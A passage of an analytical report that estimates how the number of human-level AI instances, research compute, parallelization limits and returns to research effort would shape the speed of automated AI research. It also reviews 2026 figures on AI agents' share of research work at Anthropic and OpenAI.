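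At those rates, the arrival condition gives eight years instead of 4.3. The 1.4 OOMs from longer reasoning would then bring the date forward by 2.2 years instead of 1.2 (own arithmetic), provided that developers could still afford the chips to run it. A slowdown would delay human-level AI but give developers more reason to reach it through expensive reasoning. The first systems could also stay scarce for longer, because larger models would take longer to replace them. By November 2026, however, Epoch AI's figures for the leading companies' compute spending showed little sign of a slowdown.

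## How the number of instances affects the speed of later progress

An AI company would probably use some of its first human-level instances for AI research. If they find more efficient algorithms, the same chips can run more instances, which can do more research. The number of instances the company can run at first determines how much labour this feedback loop starts with. But a thousand times as many instances won't make research a thousand times as fast, because researchers need chips for their experiments, repeat one another's work and use up the easiest ideas first.

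### Labour and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put these limits into one equation:

- Rate at which algorithms improve = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and θ is a constant. Labour includes human researchers and AI instances, and the number of instances grows in proportion to A. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last.

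F combines compute and labour into research effort. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and effort can grow without limit. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on effort, however many researchers there are. When the two inputs count equally and each is a multiple of its starting value, the formula is:

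- F = [(K^ρ + L^ρ) ÷ 2]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of K × L.

Suppose a company has 2,000 human researchers and keeps its compute for experiments fixed. It then adds either 20,000 AI instances (Greenblatt's estimate for a system that costs ten times as much as an expert) or 20 million (about the 2030 figure from several of the BlueDot Impact methods). The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve than with the human researchers alone, if nobody duplicates work (λ = 1).

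| How well labour replaces compute | Speed with 20,000 instances | Speed with 20 million instances |
|---|---|---|
| Well (σ = 2.58) | 5.0 times | 3,200 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 3.3 times | 100 times |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

All figures in this paragraph are this report's own calculations. When labour substitutes easily for compute, progress is about 650 times slower with 20,000 instances than with 20 million. When labour substitutes poorly, the difference is only 9%, because the company can't run enough experiments with either number of instances. Duplicated work also reduces the difference. If λ is 0.5, the speeds in the first row fall to 2.2 and 57 times.

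Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and labour are good substitutes. Comparing the change in relative prices with the change in compute per researcher gave the value of 2.58 in the table.

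However, frontier models also grew, so a realistic experiment takes more compute than it used to. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless the number of experiments also increases.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked data, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, but the second estimate is supposed to show how companies vary that number. The first estimate falls to 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests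 that companies ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Whether σ is above or below 1 matters less than the theory suggests. At σ = 0.89, fixed compute would limit the speed-up to about 270 times, which would hardly constrain progress in the first few years. At σ = 0.5, the limit would be two times (own arithmetic). Better researchers may also need less compute. If they could predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

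### Competing for the same chips

In the example so far, the instances have their own chips. If they run on the company's research chips instead, each one leaves less compute for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that this is a serious problem, because AI companies are short of compute for experiments rather than short of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini programme, who guessed that ten times as much compute would make the programme about five times as fast. If ten times as much compute and ten times as many researchers would together make it ten times as fast, the extra researchers alone would only double its speed (own arithmetic).

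The magazine concludes that a company should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. This is too strong if the chips can run many of them. In the example, suppose all the research chips could run 20,000 instances. Moving 1% of the chips from experiments to instances would reduce the experiments by 1% but add 200 researchers, or 10% of the original staff, which is worthwhile. If the chips could run only 2,000 instances, the same move would add just 1% to the staff, and the company would gain nothing. By the earlier calculation, a company whose AI cost 100 times as much as an expert would be in this position even on a budget of $15 million an hour, and might sensibly run none of it for research.

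The next table gives the share of research chips that the company should use for instances, and the speed it then reaches.

| How well labour replaces compute | If the chips could run 20,000 | If the chips could run 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Well (σ = 2.58) | 97% of chips, 3.6 times | Nearly all chips, 3,200 times |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 45% of chips, 1.7 times | 50% of chips, 50 times |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 16% of chips, 1.3 times | 1% of chips, 2.0 times |

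In the bottom row, a company that could run 20 million AI researchers would choose to run only about 200,000. The hardware could therefore support many more instances than may actually be doing AI research. All figures are this report's own calculations.

AI companies already find it worthwhile to use some of their research compute to run systems much weaker than human-level AI. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been very small, so we can't infer from this growth how many experiments OpenAI gave up.

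### Dividing and recombining the work

A company with plenty of chips might still be unable to use millions of researchers at once. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models have no such limit. In those models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even if there are already billions of them. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

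Trammell proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. These limit how many researchers can be useful at once. In AI research, the steps of a training run must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans, which gets harder as their number grows.

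The effect on progress depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it makes no difference.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

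AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New instances start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without any training, so Trammell expects the ceiling to jump when they replace human researchers. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than it did with Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently. He expects developers to make instances more diverse eventually.

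Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem to find out when additional agents stop helping. The ceiling matters more to a company with 20 million instances than to one with 20,000. If a company could coordinate at most 50,000 researchers (an invented figure), 20 million instances would do at most two and a half times as much research as 20,000 (own arithmetic). Starting with few instances would then slow research much less than the thousandfold difference in numbers suggests.

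### Whether the feedback strengthens itself

The feedback makes progress accelerate only if each round of research adds more labour than the next round needs. Economists measure this with r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, experiments are not a bottleneck and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Five doublings would take 30 months if r is 1, 24 if r is 1.2 and 17 if r is 1.9. If r is 0.8, each doubling would take longer than the last, and five would take 44 months (own arithmetic, with λ = 1).

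*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three subfields of AI research. At these values, progress would accelerate. But the data are limited, and such estimates have often measured training efficiency, while the number of instances depends on inference efficiency. If algorithmic gains reduce the parameters and training data needed by the same factor, doubling training efficiency lets the same chips run only 1.4 times as many instances. This halves r, to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress would slow down (own arithmetic). The company could offset some of this by using the rest of the gain to train better AI researchers.

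Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mainly measures inference efficiency. He estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the laboratories' research staff grows about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, just above the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli also objects to adding up researchers as if quality didn't matter. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, more instances help only with the research tasks that AI can do. By his baseline figures, unlimited instances can speed up research at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold (own arithmetic) if it can do 90%. The number of instances therefore matters more as AI approaches human level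 across all research tasks.

Progress accelerates only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency improved too slowly. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are poor and the model leaves out experimental compute. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations, which is a more dependable result. If he is right, the supply of AI researchers is more likely to hold back acceleration than their range of skills.

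### Would long reasoning slow the transition?

Some people conclude that reliance on long reasoning will make the transition from human-level to far superhuman AI slower, and perhaps safer, because the first systems will be too few to speed up research much and each further gain in ability will take several times as much reasoning as the last. The tables above support this conclusion if labour is a good substitute for experiments. If labour is a poor substitute, the transition would be slow even with 20 million instances, so reliance on long reasoning makes little difference to its speed.

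One reply is that AI can write much faster than people can think. A large model can write about 100 tokens per second around the clock. If a person thinks at one token per second for eight hours a day, the model produces 300 times as many tokens a day. A system that can solve a hard research problem may therefore solve it sooner than a person would, even if few copies are running. But it loses this advantage if solving the problem takes it more than 300 times as many tokens as a person and it has to write them one after another.

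Another reply is that even a system that needs a great deal of compute might discover a way to do the same work with much less. If it found a method that used a hundredth of the compute, the same chips could run 2 million instances instead of 20,000. The cost of a given benchmark score has been falling fast enough, on average, that this improvement would take a little under two years anyway (own arithmetic). The first instances would therefore only have to speed up a process that is already quick. They would still need compute to test their ideas, and the company might have little left after running the instances themselves.

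A slow transition can also begin earlier. In the previous section's example, longer reasoning gave a developer 1,400 instances two years before it would otherwise have had any, and 31,000 a year later. Suppose the 1,400 instances work alongside 2,000 human researchers for the first year and the 31,000 do so for the second, with experiments run on other chips. Over those two years, the developer does 5.4 years' worth of ordinary research at σ = 1, and 3.1 years' worth at σ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). Far superhuman AI could then arrive sooner, even though the gap between the first human-level system and far superhuman AI is longer.

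The argument for a slower transition is therefore reasonable for the first year or so after human-level AI arrives, but it gives much less reason to expect superhuman AI to arrive later.

### What agents have contributed so far

AI agents already do a lot of AI research work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures for August 2026, which show that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborates closely with people in over 90% of the work, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

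The figure of 30,000 agents counts running copies, which are not human-level instances, and doesn't measure how much work they do. Anthropic's engineers had earlier estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If 2,000 researchers became four times as productive with 30,000 agents, the agents would add the work of 6,000 people, or one person for every five agents (own arithmetic, with an invented number of researchers). The true contribution is probably smaller, because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

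These figures also come from the company itself. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but it didn't publish the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the 26%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of AI and offer more detailed answer options. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, which may make independent checks easier.

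Spending on agents has also risen quickly at OpenAI. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That would pay for two hours of an expert's time at Greenblatt's rate of $300 an hour. This spending suggests that OpenAI considers the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

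Some work still depends on people. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, as one would expect when agents speed up only part of a job. Research judgement may be another bottleneck. R&D World describes a test in which agents had six days and a $3,000 budget to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The paper's authors then graded the work as they would a conference submission. High Learning Rate's *Research Agents Miss the Research* (2026) reports that in both cases the agents completed the engineering, but the authors clearly rejected the result. This is only two cases, and in Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

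*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. It multiplies three quantities:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
2. Raising the logarithm of efficiency by one unit, which means multiplying efficiency by 2.7, raises the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 6.5 points.
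3. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, it rose about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. If it doubled, it rose about 4% per point (own arithmetic).

However, an average over the whole period can hide recent acceleration. If the entire fourfold rise came from the last eight points, it would average 19% per point, which exceeds the threshold (own arithmetic). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the effect per point as probably increasing, and so doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. That acceleration might still end early if AI improves only some parts of training. For instance, if two processes each use half of the compute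 and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100, total compute falls by only about half (own arithmetic).

We can't tell how well labour replaces experiments from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled by November 2026. In the 2,000-researcher example, a fourfold increase in labour would speed up progress 2.3-fold if labour is a good substitute, 2.0-fold if it is a moderate one and 1.6-fold if it is a poor one (own arithmetic). Estimates of a company's progress are too rough to distinguish these results. The difference would become clear only after labour had grown much more than compute for experiments, which may not happen until there are already many human-level instances.
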